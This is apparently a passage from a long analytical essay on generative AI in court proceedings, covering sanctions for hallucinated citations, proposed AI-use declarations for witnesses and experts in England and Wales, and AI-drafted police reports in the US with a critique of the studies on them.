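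The tribunal did not divide the six months between the error and the lies, but the judge's first response gives some idea of what the penalty for the error alone might have been. He was ready to accept an apology and some training, though he believed at the time that a member of staff was to blame. The lies reopened the question of contempt, and those proceedings were still under way when the tribunal gave its reasons. In a New York case on Charlotin's tracker, another lawyer blamed viruses and malware, and the court imposed a $1,500 penalty.

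Even so, a registered foreign lawyer in England whom the regulator never accused of dishonesty received a harsher penalty than the one imposed in Toronto. The regulator was prosecuting him before the Solicitors Disciplinary Tribunal over a criminal conviction for employing a client who had no right to work. His written defence contained misleading quotations and citations from AI. *UK tribunal bans foreign lawyer over AI-generated false case citations* (Dino, 2026) reports that after the regulator pointed them out, he admitted using AI and sent an explanation, also drafted with AI, that contained further errors. He told the tribunal that he lacked the expertise to check the output. *76 UK Cases of AI Hallucinated/False Citations* (Lee, 2026) dates the decision to 25 August 2026 and notes that the tribunal would have struck him off for the AI misuse alone.

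The two lawyers behaved very differently once they were caught. The Toronto lawyer's tribunal found genuine remorse and an "out of character" lapse, and she and the regulator had jointly proposed the six months. *Lawyer struck off for using fake AI-generated cases before SDT* (Rose, 2026) reports that the English tribunal, which had never dealt with AI hallucinations before, found a "persistent lack of insight". A lawyer may submit a first invented citation out of ignorance, but one who repeats it in the letter of explanation has already been warned. Two cases under different regulators cannot establish a standard penalty, and a tribunal already dealing with a criminal conviction may have been less lenient.

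The Toronto case also gives some support to disclosure. Under a responsibility rule, nobody asks a lawyer about AI until something has gone wrong, when admitting its use is humiliating. The lawyer in that case told the regulator that she had lied out of embarrassment and shock. If she had been asked routinely at filing, she could have truthfully said yes without embarrassment.

These punishments have much less force against people who represent themselves, because they have no licence to lose and often cannot pay a fine. Heavy penalties could also discourage them from using AI, which may be their only source of legal help. The Civil Justice Council's working group had no remit to cover these litigants, but its final report called for urgent work on guidance for them.

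### Why known cases do not show how common the problem is

Charlotin had identified 2,334 cases worldwide by 23 November 2026, according to *Meet the researcher tracking hallucinations in legal filings* (Robert, 2026). Eleven months earlier, Bloomberg Government's *AI-Faked Cases Become Core Issue Irritating Overworked Judges* (2025) put the total at 712, about 90% of them from 2025. But the quarterly count fell during 2026, from 462 in the first quarter to 435 in the second and 376 in the third, with 117 so far in the fourth. Charlotin attributes the fall to better AI models and thinks there are not that many cases, all things considered.

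Some of the fall is probably due to delays in finding cases. The four figures for 2026 add up to 1,390, leaving 944 cases from earlier years. That is 232 more than Bloomberg Government's total, so Charlotin seems to have added many older decisions later. The counts for the latest quarters will probably grow in the same way. A real decline is still plausible, since current models invent fewer sources, but its size is uncertain.

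The tracker counts a case only when a court has discussed AI use more than in passing and, with a few exceptions, has found or implied that someone relied on invented material. Many filings will never get that far. An opponent may miss the false citation, or the parties may settle before anyone looks. Rule 11 also keeps some cases from judges, because an opponent who wants sanctions must first give the lawyer 21 days to withdraw or correct the paper. If the lawyer does so, the opponent cannot file the motion, and the judge may never hear of it.

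Counts differ even for the same courts. UNC Law Library compared three counts in early June 2026 and found 1,058 US cases on Charlotin's tracker, 889 decisions with a warning label on Lexis and 797 on Westlaw. Coverage varies more between countries, because US court records are easier to search than most. In the UK, Lee's *100 UK AI Hallucination Cases & Fake Citations Tracker* (2026) reached 100 entries in October, but it includes suspected and disputed cases.

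The number of filings found to contain invented cases can also rise while a smaller share of lawyers who use AI make the mistake, because judges learn to look for such cases and more lawyers use AI. Calculating a rate requires knowing how many filings lawyers prepared with AI, which courts mostly do not record. A disclosure rule might supply that figure if lawyers obeyed it, but research on journals gives little reason to expect that they would.

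For the same reason, the trackers cannot show which lawyers are most careless. In Pfefferkorn's sample, 90% of the firms were solo practices or had no more than 25 lawyers. This may be because such firms make up much of the American profession, or because they often lack support staff to check citations before filing, but the sample cannot separate these explanations. People representing themselves account for about 60% of Charlotin's US cases, 64% of Lee's UK entries and 81% of the Canadian decisions counted by Courtready, a Toronto website. Lee warns that the UK figures do not show whether some groups make errors at higher rates than others.

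The mix of errors may be changing too. Tom Macintosh Zheng, who runs the Canadian count, told Law Times that newer models produce far more realistic citations and also cite real cases that have nothing to do with the point. In its notes on the suspended lawyer's filings, the Ontario regulator asks whether some authorities exist and how others are relevant. Irrelevant cases are harder to catch than invented ones, so trackers probably miss more of them.

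## Witness statements and expert reports in court

Nobody can look up what a witness remembers the way a lawyer can look up a case cited in an opponent's brief. The court has only the witness's account, so it matters who chose the words as well as whether they are accurate. According to the law firm CMS, the Lady Chief Justice, the most senior judge in England and Wales, told a House of Lords committee in June 2026 that many judges find AI-assisted submissions from people without lawyers more helpful and easier to digest. Similar editing would make a witness's evidence less useful, because a judge learns something from the witness's hesitations and gaps.

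The other side tests an expert's opinion in cross-examination by asking how she reached it and what she ruled out. She can properly rely on other people's data and on software if she can explain what she did with them. An expert who let a chatbot reach the conclusion may be unable to answer these questions.

*AI-generated statements condemned by the Court of Appeal* (Dolan and Hill, 2026) gives the main requirements for a statement that a police officer or lawyer writes for a witness. The statement must accurately reflect the witness's own uninfluenced evidence and keep to facts, and the witness must read it or hear it read before signing.

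### The Civil Justice Council's review

According to the Civil Justice Council's *Use of AI in preparing court documents*, the review began in January 2025, when the Council agreed to set up a working group on lawyers' use of AI. The group later asked for its remit to include experts' own use.

The rules already required a witness statement to be in the witness's own words where practicable. The White Book, the standard commentary on civil procedure, had concluded that this generally appears to rule out drafting a statement with generative AI. In February 2026 the Civil Justice Council nevertheless proposed that trial witness statements include a declaration that AI had not generated the content, including by "altering, embellishing, strengthening, diluting or rephrasing the witness's evidence". For statements that a party files before trial, the name of the responsible lawyer would be enough.

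The consultation produced no agreement on witness statements. Local Government Lawyer's *Civil Justice Council consultation highlights concerns over use of AI* reports on the working group's summer update. Some respondents feared that AI might "reshape, embellish or otherwise influence evidence" in ways that were not immediately apparent. The group thought that many of these concerns predated AI. It had not yet decided whether a declaration would add anything to statements of truth, the duty to hand over relevant documents, and cross-examination.

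The final report, published in late October, came down in favour of declarations by both witnesses and experts. They are among its 15 recommendations.

| | February 2026 proposal | October 2026 recommendation |
|---|---|---|
| Witness of fact | The lawyer declares that AI did not generate the content of a trial statement, or rephrase it | The witness declares that AI did not generate or influence the statement's substantive content |
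| Expert | The expert explains any AI use beyond administrative tasks and names the tools | The expert declares any AI use that generated or influenced the report's substantive content, in enough detail for others to test it |
| What needs no declaration | Spelling, grammar, transcription, formatting and accessibility software | Any use that did not generate or influence substantive content |

As Legal Futures quotes the report, the witness would declare that she had not prepared the statement with an AI tool that "generated or influenced its substantive content". In Local Government Lawyer's version, she would declare that any AI used in the preparation had not generated or influenced that content. Both versions allow her to use AI, and Carolino notes that the declaration would not bar any particular tool. Lawyers who prepare and sign statements themselves would make the declaration only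 if they were giving evidence as witnesses of fact.

With the change from lawyer to witness, the person signing knows whether the witness used ChatGPT at home, which a lawyer may not know. But the witness may not know what software her lawyer used to turn an interview into a draft, and she would be signing for that too. In the business courts, the lawyer must also certify that the statement follows the rules, but the general civil rules don't require this.

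None of this is binding unless the committee that writes the civil procedure rules adopts it. For now, witnesses in England and Wales sign the existing statement of truth, and judges decide how far to trust a statement that AI may have altered.

### A transcript that AI has tidied

Suppose the homeowner with the cracked wall tells her lawyer, on a recording, "It was spring, I think, maybe a bit after they started digging." A chatbot tidies the transcript to read "The crack appeared in spring, shortly after the digging started." The edit removes her doubt about both the season and the order of events, although it adds no new fact and she would probably say that it had only corrected her grammar. The neighbour's lawyer no longer has an obvious reason to ask how sure she is. Because AI has influenced the substance of the statement, she could not truthfully make the October declaration. She could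 if the chatbot had removed only the "ums" and repeated words.

The statement would be harder to classify if the chatbot had kept her doubts and only smoothed her English. The February wording would have covered this, because the chatbot had rephrased her evidence, but the October wording might not, because her claims would be unchanged. She could truthfully declare that AI had not influenced the substance and still break the separate rule that a statement should be in her own words. The working group says the declaration is meant to protect that rule, so the declaration and the rule ought to match.

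An English judge faced a similar problem in April 2026 in *Godwin v Godwin*, a dispute between two brothers over how to lay their father to rest. One brother and his former wife had filed statements that mentioned limited help from a "digital assistant". The assistant was ChatGPT, according to Reed Smith's *(A)I believe that the facts stated in this witness statement are true*. Both witnesses said they had written first drafts in Word and used ChatGPT only for grammar, spelling and presentation. According to CMS, they said it had not added, removed or rearranged any words.

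The court did not have the first drafts, so the judge could not be sure that the statements were in the witnesses' own words. He saw no good reason for capable people to use ChatGPT when Word has a spelling and grammar checker. He could not rule out that ChatGPT had supplied the phrase "digital assistant", and he approached the witnesses' evidence cautiously.

If the two witnesses were right about what ChatGPT did, they could both have made the October declaration truthfully. It would have helped them little, because it would have given the judge another assurance he could not check. The first drafts would have helped much more. Proctor's *AI witness coaching derails UK rape trial* (2026) advises Australian lawyers who run a statement through a chatbot to keep the first draft, in case they need to show that the chatbot invented nothing.

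Even plain transcription can alter a witness's evidence, for example by dropping the "not" from "I did not see him". The Civil Justice Council found no general rule requiring lawyers to check automatic transcripts. Hilborne (2026), in *Family justice "at risk from AI transcription tools"*, reports a warning that social workers' use of such tools is "impacting the integrity of written documents" and poses significant risks for family justice. The October wording deals with this better than a fixed list of exempt tasks, because a transcription error that changes the meaning has influenced the substance, though the witness would still have to notice the error.

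Translation is harder still, because a witness who speaks no English cannot check the English text. The current rules require a translator to certify the translation. In February the working group asked whether to allow publicly available machine translation if the party names the tool, so that the other side can run the original through it and compare the results.

### A statement that AI drafts and the witness corrects

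Now suppose the lawyer gives the interview transcript to a chatbot and asks for a full statement. The draft gives the date as March, where the homeowner said spring, and names the foundations as the cause. She corrects the date, deletes the sentence about the foundations and signs. Every fact left in the statement came from her. But the draft also left out an old hairline crack in the same wall that she had mentioned, and she did not notice because she was only checking the text in front of her.

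Read literally, the declaration is false, since AI generated the statement and the homeowner only corrected it. A judge who looked only at the result would compare the signed statement with the recording and find that AI had influenced it by leaving things out. If the draft had left out nothing important, the judge might find no influence at all, but the homeowner could hardly know that without going through the recording herself, so she would be unwise to sign.

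Her lawyer could have made the same omission without AI, and the business courts let lawyers take primary responsibility for drafting. But a lawyer who drafts by hand has to decide whether to include the old crack and can explain that decision later, while one who checks a chatbot's draft may never realise the question came up.

A recent criminal case, *R v Gibson*, shows how far a draft can depart from a witness's account without inventing anything. Dolan and Hill describe how a police officer gave Microsoft's Copilot a victim's interview transcript and asked for "the most impactful victim personal statement possible", written to meet the higher harm category in the sentencing guideline. Victims use these statements to tell the sentencing court how a crime affected them. The officer added that he wanted the highest sentence and a text that would make a judge weep.

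The sentencing judge was not misled by the statement and relied only on the victim's real account that the offender wore a balaclava and that she feared he meant to kill her. The Court of Appeal therefore held in September 2026 that the statement had not increased the sentence, and rejected that ground of appeal. It called the officer's conduct "deplorable" and said that no criminal case should ever rely on a statement prepared in this way. The officer is off frontline duties and under investigation.

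The statement's main fault was its emphasis. It drew on what the victim had said, so a rule against invented facts would not have dealt with this fault. The word "influenced" covers emphasis, which is a good reason to keep it despite its vagueness. Dolan and Hill regard the officer's corruption of the evidence as the real offence and AI as the means. He could have written the same statement without AI, though it would have taken longer and he might have been more embarrassed.

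There is also a case for AI drafting, at least in small disputes. CMS reports that Garfield AI, an AI-based law firm authorised by the solicitors' regulator, won its first trial in May 2026. Garfield prepared the witness statements and case papers, and a barrister argued the claim for a freelancer's unpaid fees. The firm takes claims of up to £10,000, for which the rules on the form of statements are much looser. If the October declaration applied to these claims, clients might have to give up the cheap help that makes it possible for them to sue.

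### A witness who rehearses with a chatbot

In June 2026, the Court of Appeal considered a witness's use of AI for rehearsal in *R v FGD*. The complainant in a rape trial at Lewes Crown Court had produced screenshots during cross-examination when challenged about her whereabouts. The court then ordered an examination of her phone, which found a summary of her recollections followed by mock cross-examination questions with suggested answers. According to Slaughter and May's *AI as witness coach*, she had fed material into an AI tool, which offered to show her "how strong and consistent" her account was.

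English courts let lawyers familiarise witnesses with the courtroom and the process of giving evidence, but do not let anyone coach them on the topics in dispute. According to the law firm Dechert, the ban exists because coaching can contaminate a witness's memory, and it applies in both civil and criminal cases. In one criminal case, the judge decided that the complainant, the only prosecution witness, had in effect been coached, and he stopped the trial as an abuse of process. Legal Futures' *Civil and criminal courts put focus on witnesses' use of AI* (2026) gives his reasons.

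The Court of Appeal agreed that the AI's help was coaching but reversed the trial judge's decision and ordered a retrial. The witness's main evidence was a recording made soon after she went to the police. Canadian Lawyer's *UK trial halts over witness' AI use* quotes the lead judgment's point that coaching usually happens in private with no full record, whereas everything the AI "coach" had provided was "fully recorded" and could go before the jury. The court still warned that all witnesses should be "firmly discouraged" from preparing with AI, and that in an extreme case a judge might have to consider excluding the evidence.

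The October declaration would not have covered this case, even if it applied in criminal courts. The complainant gave her account before she rehearsed with AI, so AI did not influence it. The risk was that rehearsing would affect her answers in the witness box, which no declaration in a written statement covers.

Suppose the homeowner rehearses with a chatbot one evening, "getting the dates straight", and it suggests that the crack must have come after the excavation. A week later she types her statement herself without opening the chatbot. Under Legal Futures' version of the declaration, she could say that she had not prepared the statement with an AI tool, even though one of its main assertions may have come from the chatbot. The working group wants to prevent this.

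A witness may not know that a chatbot has changed her memory. Proctor cites research by Samantha Chan and colleagues, *Conversational AI Powered by Large Language Models Amplifies False Memories in Witness Interviews*. A witness whose memory has been changed in this way will make the declaration in good faith, but it will be wrong. The declaration might still help if lawyers explain it at their first meeting with a witness, before she has discussed the case with a chatbot.

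### Whether witnesses can tell what "influenced" covers

Law360's *Lawyers Left Guessing On AI Influence In Witness Statements* reports that lawyers say they cannot tell how much the word "influence" covers, and worry that it could include even routine preparation and research. A company director might use an AI search tool to find the emails she wrote in 2023, read them and then describe the meeting they refer to. The search influenced her statement in the ordinary sense, since she would have written something else if it had found different emails. But a paralegal who brought her the same emails would have influenced it just as much.

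The Association of Personal Injury Lawyers warned during the consultation that declarations could lead to "satellite litigation", in which the parties argue over the declaration instead of the claim (Legal Futures). The association still agreed that trial statements should always be in the witness's own words, and would limit AI to basic functions such as correcting grammar and spelling. In February an expert speaking to Pinsent Masons, a law firm, welcomed the proposals but called for precision.

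Legal Futures reports that, under the working group's approach, the declaration concerns what AI has done to the statement, whichever tool the witness chose. The rule will therefore not become outdated as AI spreads through ordinary software, and nobody has to argue about whether a grammar checker counts as AI. It also gives the company director a sensible question to ask, which is whether her statement contains anything she did not remember or would not have said in that way. Her statement contains nothing of that kind if the emails only reminded her of what happened.

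But the result of using AI can be hard to see without an earlier version to compare. In *Godwin* the judge had only the finished statements and could not tell what ChatGPT had changed. Judges would have the same problem under the new rule, so the declaration needs a record-keeping rule to support it. The working group made a similar point in February, writing that AI-prepared statements might mislead unless lawyers had to keep notes or audio of the interview. Lawyers in the business courts must already keep notes. Elsewhere, a witness who uses a chatbot at home could at least keep her first draft and the chat. The *FGD* judgment suggests that a full record can save a witness's evidence as well as discredit it.

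The Supreme Court of New South Wales requires every affidavit and witness statement to state that AI was not used to generate its content, according to the Civil Justice Council. In exceptional cases a party may ask the court's permission to use AI for an annex or exhibit, and must then give details of the proposed use. The court's practice note also restricts the use of AI in expert reports.

A witness in New South Wales needs to remember only what she did, which is easier than judging how AI affected her statement, as the English proposal would require. If she asked a chatbot for a draft, threw it away and started again, she could probably sign either declaration. If she kept two of its paragraphs word for word because they were exactly what she remembered, the New South Wales declaration would be false, but under the English proposal she might argue that AI had not influenced the substance.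 The New South Wales rule seems to protect a witness's memory better, while the English proposal seems fairer to people who need help with writing. A witness with dyslexia, for instance, may be unable to write a clear statement without software, and may lose little of her own account when it rewrites her sentences.

Dolan and Hill suggest a smaller change: amending the statement of truth so that signers either confirm that the statement is their own work and not AI's, or disclose that AI helped. The House of Lords recently introduced this kind of disclosure for written evidence to its committees. Disclosure would suit a court less well, since a judge would still have to work out what the AI's help had changed.

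### What experts would have to disclose

The Civil Justice Council proposed a declaration of non-use for witnesses but disclosure for experts, because AI may properly contribute to an expert's evidence as long as the expert identifies and explains its use. In a 2025 survey by Bond Solon, a training company, 20% of 525 expert witnesses said they had used AI in the role.

The main dispute has been over how much detail experts should give. The February proposal would have required them to explain every use of AI beyond administrative tasks and name every tool. CMS notes that the Law Society supported this, while the Bar Council, which represents barristers, was concerned that experts would have no guidance on how much to explain. The working group itself worried that naming the tool in a declaration might suggest that some responsibility had moved from the signer to the software.

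Mrs Justice Joanna Smith, who helped lead the review, described the final version to a conference of expert witnesses in November. *UK judge instructs expert witnesses to be transparent about AI use* (So, 2026) reports that she expects the declaration to cover the method and confirm that AI was appropriate for the purpose, but to name the tool only in exceptional cases. For example, a surveyor giving expert evidence on the homeowner's wall might write that she inspected it herself, dictated her findings, had AI arrange them into a draft and checked the draft against her photographs. The neighbour's lawyer could then ask whether "most likely" was her phrase or the software's.

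A surveyor who gives expert evidence has to state in her declaration at what stage she used AI. A general note that she used it "to assist with drafting" would not help much, because it could describe a surveyor who formed her opinion first or one who asked a chatbot why walls crack and then went to the site looking for its answer.

Smith urged experts to start disclosing their use of AI without waiting for a rule. She warned that those who fail to mention AI that influenced their evidence, even indirectly, could face searching questions in cross-examination. She also advised them to raise any intended use with their instructing solicitors. In her view, the main risk is "the outsourcing of your opinions to an AI agent", which could happen even if every sentence in the report is correct.

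In *Cornwall Council v M*, a 2026 family court case, an independent social worker used Copilot to generate a parenting assessment, assessments of relatives who might care for the children, and a later addendum. According to So, the judge found that AI had influenced a significant part of the expert's report and could not give the evidence much weight. A court in that position loses a professional's view of who should look after a child, and it may be too late to commission another without delaying the decision.

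In *Kohls v. Ellison*, an expert on misinformation used AI to help draft a sworn declaration for a federal court in Minnesota, and the declaration cited academic articles that did not exist. The court excluded his evidence in January 2025. The Expert Witness Institute, a British professional body, describes him in *AI and the Expert Witness* as an expert on the dangers of AI, but his expertise did not prevent the error.

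The Civil Justice Council cites *Kohls* as a case in which failing to disclose AI use could lead to erroneous evidence. Disclosure might have prompted the other side to check the references sooner. But the expert could have caught the errors by looking up the references himself, and a rule making him responsible for every word already required that. *Cornwall* is a stronger case for disclosure, because checking references would not have told the judge whose assessment of the parents she was reading.

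Disclosure of AI use is more likely to work for experts than for journal authors, because an opponent has a motive to read an expert's declaration closely and a right to question the expert about it. Few journal readers could do anything with an author's AI statement. An expert who lied would also have to maintain the lie while testifying. But an honest declaration gives the opponent something to attack. CBS News' *Use of AI backfires on an expert witness at trial* reports a multimillion-dollar American lawsuit in September 2026 in which an expert had used ChatGPT to help create his report. Experts who read such stories may disclose as little as possible unless judges make clear that they will discount a report for hidden or careless use of AI, but not for use the expert can explain.

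## Police reports drafted from body-camera audio

In *R v Gibson* an officer used a chatbot to write up a victim's account. Many American police departments now buy software that drafts the officer's own account of an incident. An officer who signs an incident report is mostly a witness to what she saw, heard and did. English civil courts may soon ask witnesses to declare that AI did not influence their statements, whereas California has its officers declare that AI helped write the report.

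Ferguson (2025) points out in *Generative Suspicion and the Risks of AI-Assisted Police Reports* that a police report is often the only official record of an incident. Judges use it to decide whether there is probable cause (sufficient grounds to arrest or charge someone) and whether to hold that person before trial. It also shapes plea bargains, and if the defendant pleads guilty, nobody may ever question the officer under oath.

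### From the recording to the signature

The best-known drafting tool is Draft One, which the body-camera maker Axon launched in April 2024. Axon's *Draft One User Guide* (2026) describes the process. When an officer stops recording, the camera uploads its audio and speech recognition software transcribes it. Five minutes later she can open Draft One and choose one or more recordings. She enters the type of incident, the severity of the charge and whether she made an arrest, and picks a length between about 200 and 800 words. The software suggests details that the transcript may lack, and she can type or dictate notes in reply. A large language model then writes a first-person narrative.

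Axon's product manager told Police Magazine that the company had turned the model's creativity "down to zero" to keep it to the audio. That probably reduces embellishment, but the model still has to infer who was speaking and what they meant. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's analysis of a state bill, *SB 524* (2025), describes a medical case in which an AI system recorded an HIV-positive patient as an intravenous drug user after the patient mentioned pine needles in the yard.

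Draft One leaves a bracketed gap where the transcript lacks something a report would normally contain, such as "[INSERT method of speed determination]" in a sample narrative of a traffic stop. The officer must fill in or delete every gap before she can submit the report. As further safeguards, departments can have the software insert obvious errors for her to remove, and can require a minimum amount of editing. She then types her name under a statement that she has reviewed the report and believes it to be "an accurate representation of my recollection of the reported events". However, she can copy up to half the draft in short pieces before the software prompts her for her name.

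Draft One uses only the audio. The smell of alcohol, a shaking hand or a suspect's open palms will be missing from the draft unless someone mentioned them aloud or the officer adds them. The bracketed gaps help with routine items, such as how the officer measured the speed, but the model can't detect an unusual detail that nobody mentioned. Axon therefore advises officers to say aloud what they see and repeat what people tell them, and to translate aloud because the tool works only in English. Officers who do this get fuller drafts. But if an officer says "he's reaching" in a tense moment, the remark is recorded and then carried into the report, and a reader may think the recording independently confirms the report when both come from the same remark.

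The best-known error became public in January 2026. A television in Heber City, Utah, was playing Disney's *The Princess and the Frog* during a police call, and the AI draft described the officer turning into a frog. SmarterArticles' *AI Police Reports and Fair Trials* (2026) recounts that the department kept using AI and added more review. The article calls the frog error the safest kind the technology can make, because no sergeant would approve it. It considers a single wrong preposition more worrying, since a suspect who reached "toward" his waistband may become one who reached "into" it. Planted errors may train officers to catch absurd mistakes, but they are unlikely to help much with subtle changes in wording.

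### What California and Utah require

California's SB 524 took effect on 1 January 2026. It requires every law enforcement agency in the state to have a policy with these elements, according to the text that CalMatters publishes:

- The report must name each AI program used and state that "This report was written either fully or in part using artificial intelligence". The notice may go on each page or in the body of the text.
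- The officer must sign to verify that she reviewed the report and that its facts are true and correct.
- The agency must keep the first AI draft for as long as it keeps the report.
- The agency must keep an audit trail for the same period, showing who used the AI and which footage it drew on.
- A draft does not count as the officer's statement. Only the signed report does.

The law sets rules on disclosure, responsibility and record-keeping. An earlier version required a notice on every page. The state's public defenders sponsored the bill, and associations of police chiefs and officers opposed it. The bill's author, Senator Arreguín, argued that the products already had audit trails and saved recordings.

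Draft One deleted its first draft once an officer pasted the text into her report and closed the window. In July 2025 EFF, a digital rights group, published an investigation that quoted an Axon manager's explanation: "the last thing we want to do is create more disclosure headaches". EFF concluded that the product could not comply with the bill. Axon seems to have changed it since, because its May 2026 guide lists an "Original AI-generated draft retention report" among the records available to administrators.

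SB 524 covers tools that draft from camera recordings or from an officer's dictated report, so an officer who types notes into an ordinary chatbot seems to fall outside it. Officers do use chatbots this way. Axios' *Seattle watchdog urges police to set AI policy* (2025) describes a Seattle sergeant who admitted using AI after a complaint that ChatGPT and Grammarly had helped write internal reports. The law also sets no penalty and does not specify how courts should treat a report whose notice or first draft is missing.

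According to EFF, Utah legislated first. While the Utah bill was still under discussion, EFF described it as requiring disclosure on any police report that AI generated. Such a notice lets lawyers and researchers find the reports. The police in Lafayette, Indiana, told EFF that they could not produce a list of their Draft One reports. The sheriff's office in Palm Beach County, Florida, which requires a notice in each report, searched for the product's name and found more than 3,000 reports from a period of about four months. A notice does not show which sentences came from the software, and EFF supported California's bill largely because a retained draft would show this.

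### What prosecutors will accept

The prosecutor's office for King County, Washington, which includes Seattle, refuses AI-assisted narratives. In a September 2024 memo published by GeekWire, chief deputy Daniel Clark wrote that reports "must be produced entirely by the authoring officer". He was concerned that public chatbots might leak confidential police data. Draft One could meet the data rules, he wrote, but he expected officers to miss its smaller errors. His office had seen an otherwise excellent report that mentioned an officer who was not at the scene.

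Clark worried about officers as well as defendants. An officer who swears to a false detail may have to blame the software in court, and without the AI's draft she cannot show that she made a mistake rather than lied. Prosecutors must tell the defence about evidence that damages a witness's credibility, so they could have to disclose one such error in later cases where she testifies. Axon replied that Draft One works strictly from the transcript and that officers remain responsible for their reports, but this does not address Clark's point about the missing draft. If Axon's customers now keep first drafts, that objection is weaker, but the one about small errors is not.

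*AI Generated Police Reports* (2025), a briefing from Fair and Just Prosecution, a network of reform-minded prosecutors, uses the county as a case study and warns that AI drafting may weaken officers' accountability. Other prosecutors accept AI-assisted reports if the police disclose the use of AI. The district attorney in Santa Clara County, California, suggested this approach before SB 524 became law.

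A notice that AI helped write a police report may not give a court enough information to assess the report, as a case in Arizona showed in autumn 2026. A state trooper arrested a driver on suspicion of drink-driving at 100 miles per hour. The report mentioned the smell of alcohol and six out of six signs of intoxication in roadside tests. It ended with a note that the AI tool Truleo had helped to generate it and that the content reflected the officer's own observations. Daniel Fenzel, a commissioner of the Maricopa County Superior Court, released the driver. According to ABC News' *DUI suspect released after officer used AI in arrest report* (2026), Fenzel said the court was "unable to meaningfully weigh" whether AI had authored the allegations, and so could not determine probable cause. The case could still return to court.

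Truleo also drafts from audio, which can't record the smell of a driver's breath. Either the trooper mentioned the smell aloud or added it afterwards, or the software supplied a detail that is common in such reports. Fenzel could not tell which from the note. The state police's lawyer told ABC News that the trooper remains the author, must check the draft against the footage and answers for its accuracy. Such a rule works when the reader can check the document, as an opposing lawyer can check a brief, but a commissioner at a first hearing has little beyond the report itself. But a trooper who said nothing about AI would probably have avoided this trouble. Officers have long used stock phrases for common offences, and courts accept those reports without a notice.

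On 10 November, Maricopa County prosecutors emailed police agencies a template for disclosing AI use. The Phoenix Focal's *Maricopa County Attorney's Office Issues AI Disclosure Guidance* (2026) reports that the office admitted in the email that it did not know exactly what judges wanted. In the template, the officer states that she used AI "solely as an administrative writing aid", for grammar, organisation, formatting and clarity, and that every fact came from her own investigation.

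The template would be accurate for an officer who typed her own account and had a chatbot tidy it, but false for most users of Draft One, because that tool selects the facts from a recording and writes the first version. An officer who pasted in the template without thinking would then have signed a false statement about how she wrote the report, in addition to any errors in the report itself. A judge would also learn as little from identical wording on thousands of reports as from the statement that appeared in 95 ICLR submissions.

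Two days after the email, police in the town of Gilbert arrested a woman after a family dispute. The officer's report included Draft One's standard acknowledgement. Fenzel found no probable cause for the most serious charge, aggravated assault, mainly because the narrative recorded that she had made no specific threats and had not moved towards the alleged victim. He found probable cause for the two lesser charges, but wrote that the report carried limited weight because it revealed so little about how much the AI had contributed. The case suggests that Fenzel will accept an AI-assisted report for some purposes, but wants to know what the software did.

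### Whether the software saves time

Axon has sold Draft One mainly as a way to save time. Its launch publicity quoted an officer whose department reported spending 82% less time on reports. In *Auto-Drafting Police Reports from Noisy ASR Outputs* (Kulkarni, Yang and colleagues, 2025), a paper written mostly by Axon staff, users estimated that they saved about 22 minutes, or 42%, per report.

Adams, Barter and colleagues (2024), in *No Man's Hand*, tested whether Draft One saves officers time in the police department of Manchester, New Hampshire. They randomly assigned 42 patrol officers to use Draft One and 43 to write as usual, and measured the time between opening and submitting each of 755 reports. They found no significant difference in time between the two groups.

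The study's main estimate is very imprecise. AI-assisted reports took 30 minutes less on average, but with a standard error of 40 minutes, the true effect could be anything from 107 minutes saved to 48 minutes lost. The researchers had planned for a standard deviation of 47 minutes between reports, but in this analysis it was 519, presumably because some officers left reports open for hours or days. A second analysis used the logarithm of the time, which reduces the influence of extreme cases, and found that AI-assisted reports took about 2% less time, with a 95% range from roughly 20% less to 20% more. This range is consistent with a modest saving, but not with one of 42% or 82%.

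The result covers the whole report, including the separate entries for every person and item of property, so Draft One may have made writing the narrative faster without much affecting the total time. It also comes from one department and a 2024 version of the product built on GPT-4. Newer models probably write better drafts, but officers still have to check them and fill in the other entries.

In a survey after the trial, 48% of the officers who had used Draft One said it saved them time. On the podcast Just Science's *Just Letting AI Write Your Reports* (2026), Ian Adams, the trial's first author, calls this empirically untrue and blames confirmation bias. The trial does not quite show that, since the average time saved could be near zero even if some officers gained time and others lost it. But officers who had never used the tool rated its speed about as highly as those who had, which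 suggests that the opinions were based more on expectation than on experience. Police chiefs who judge the product by asking their officers may therefore be misled.

### What supervisors could tell from the text

Adams and other researchers then tested the quality of the reports. They asked 92 sergeants and more senior officers to judge 80 reports from the Manchester trial, 20 of them drafted with Draft One, without knowing which were which. The reviewers had approved reports for almost 22 years on average. Across 354 evaluations, they identified the AI-assisted reports no better than chance. They approved about 22% of both kinds and gave both similar marks overall, but they rated the AI-assisted reports lower on accuracy (p = 0.038).

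A p-value of 0.038 means that if AI made no difference to accuracy ratings, chance alone would still produce a gap at least this large about 4 times in 100. That would be fairly good evidence if accuracy were the only thing measured. But reviewers rated six qualities, and each gave chance another opportunity. If the six were independent and AI affected none of them, the probability that at least one would reach 0.038 is

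1 − (1 − 0.038)⁶ ≈ 0.21

or about one in five. A common correction divides the usual threshold of 0.05 by the number of tests, which gives 0.008, and the accuracy result falls well short of that. The correction would be unnecessary if the researchers had singled out accuracy in advance as the main question.

The researchers add that AI-assisted reports scored lower on all six qualities, and they give a p-value of 0.031 for this pattern. That is the probability, 2 × (1/2)⁶, that six independent comparisons would all go the same way by chance. The six ratings are not independent, however, because a reviewer who dislikes a report will tend to mark it down on everything. Six results in the same direction are therefore much more likely than this calculation suggests. All the AI ratings also concern the same 20 reports, and a few bad ones could account for the gap.

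The accuracy finding is best treated as a plausible warning that needs replication. Adams, quoted by the ACLU, a civil liberties organisation, estimates a fall from about the 50th to the 36th percentile, or roughly a third of a standard deviation, which is not trivial. But the ratings reflect how accurate the reports seemed to reviewers who had not been at the scene. A smoothly written error would seem accurate too, so the ratings may understate the problem as easily as overstate it.

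The approval figures suggest that AI's polish can fool experienced police managers, although the ACLU reads the study as a sign that it doesn't. Reviewers rated the AI-assisted reports lower on accuracy and on completeness, where a tool that works only from a transcript is bound to fall short, but approved them as often as the rest. About 90 of the ratings probably concerned AI-assisted reports, so the study could have missed a difference of less than ten percentage points in approvals. Even so, a department that responds to an error like the frog by adding another layer of supervisors should not expect them to catch much that the officer missed. A ban like King County's has a related weakness, because anyone reading a finished report is unlikely to spot a breach. Prosecutors there would do better to ask whether a department has bought the software and to check its logs.

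Axon also ran a blind study, with more favorable results. In *Comparing quality between Officer-only and Draft One report narratives*, 24 outside experts rated 118 narratives, half of them drafted with Draft One. The AI-assisted narratives scored higher on terminology (p = 0.033) and coherence (p = 0.019), and about the same on completeness, neutrality and objectivity. If multiple testing is a reason to doubt the accuracy result, it is also a reason to doubt these improvements. With five qualities tested, the corrected threshold is 0.01, and neither improvement meets it.

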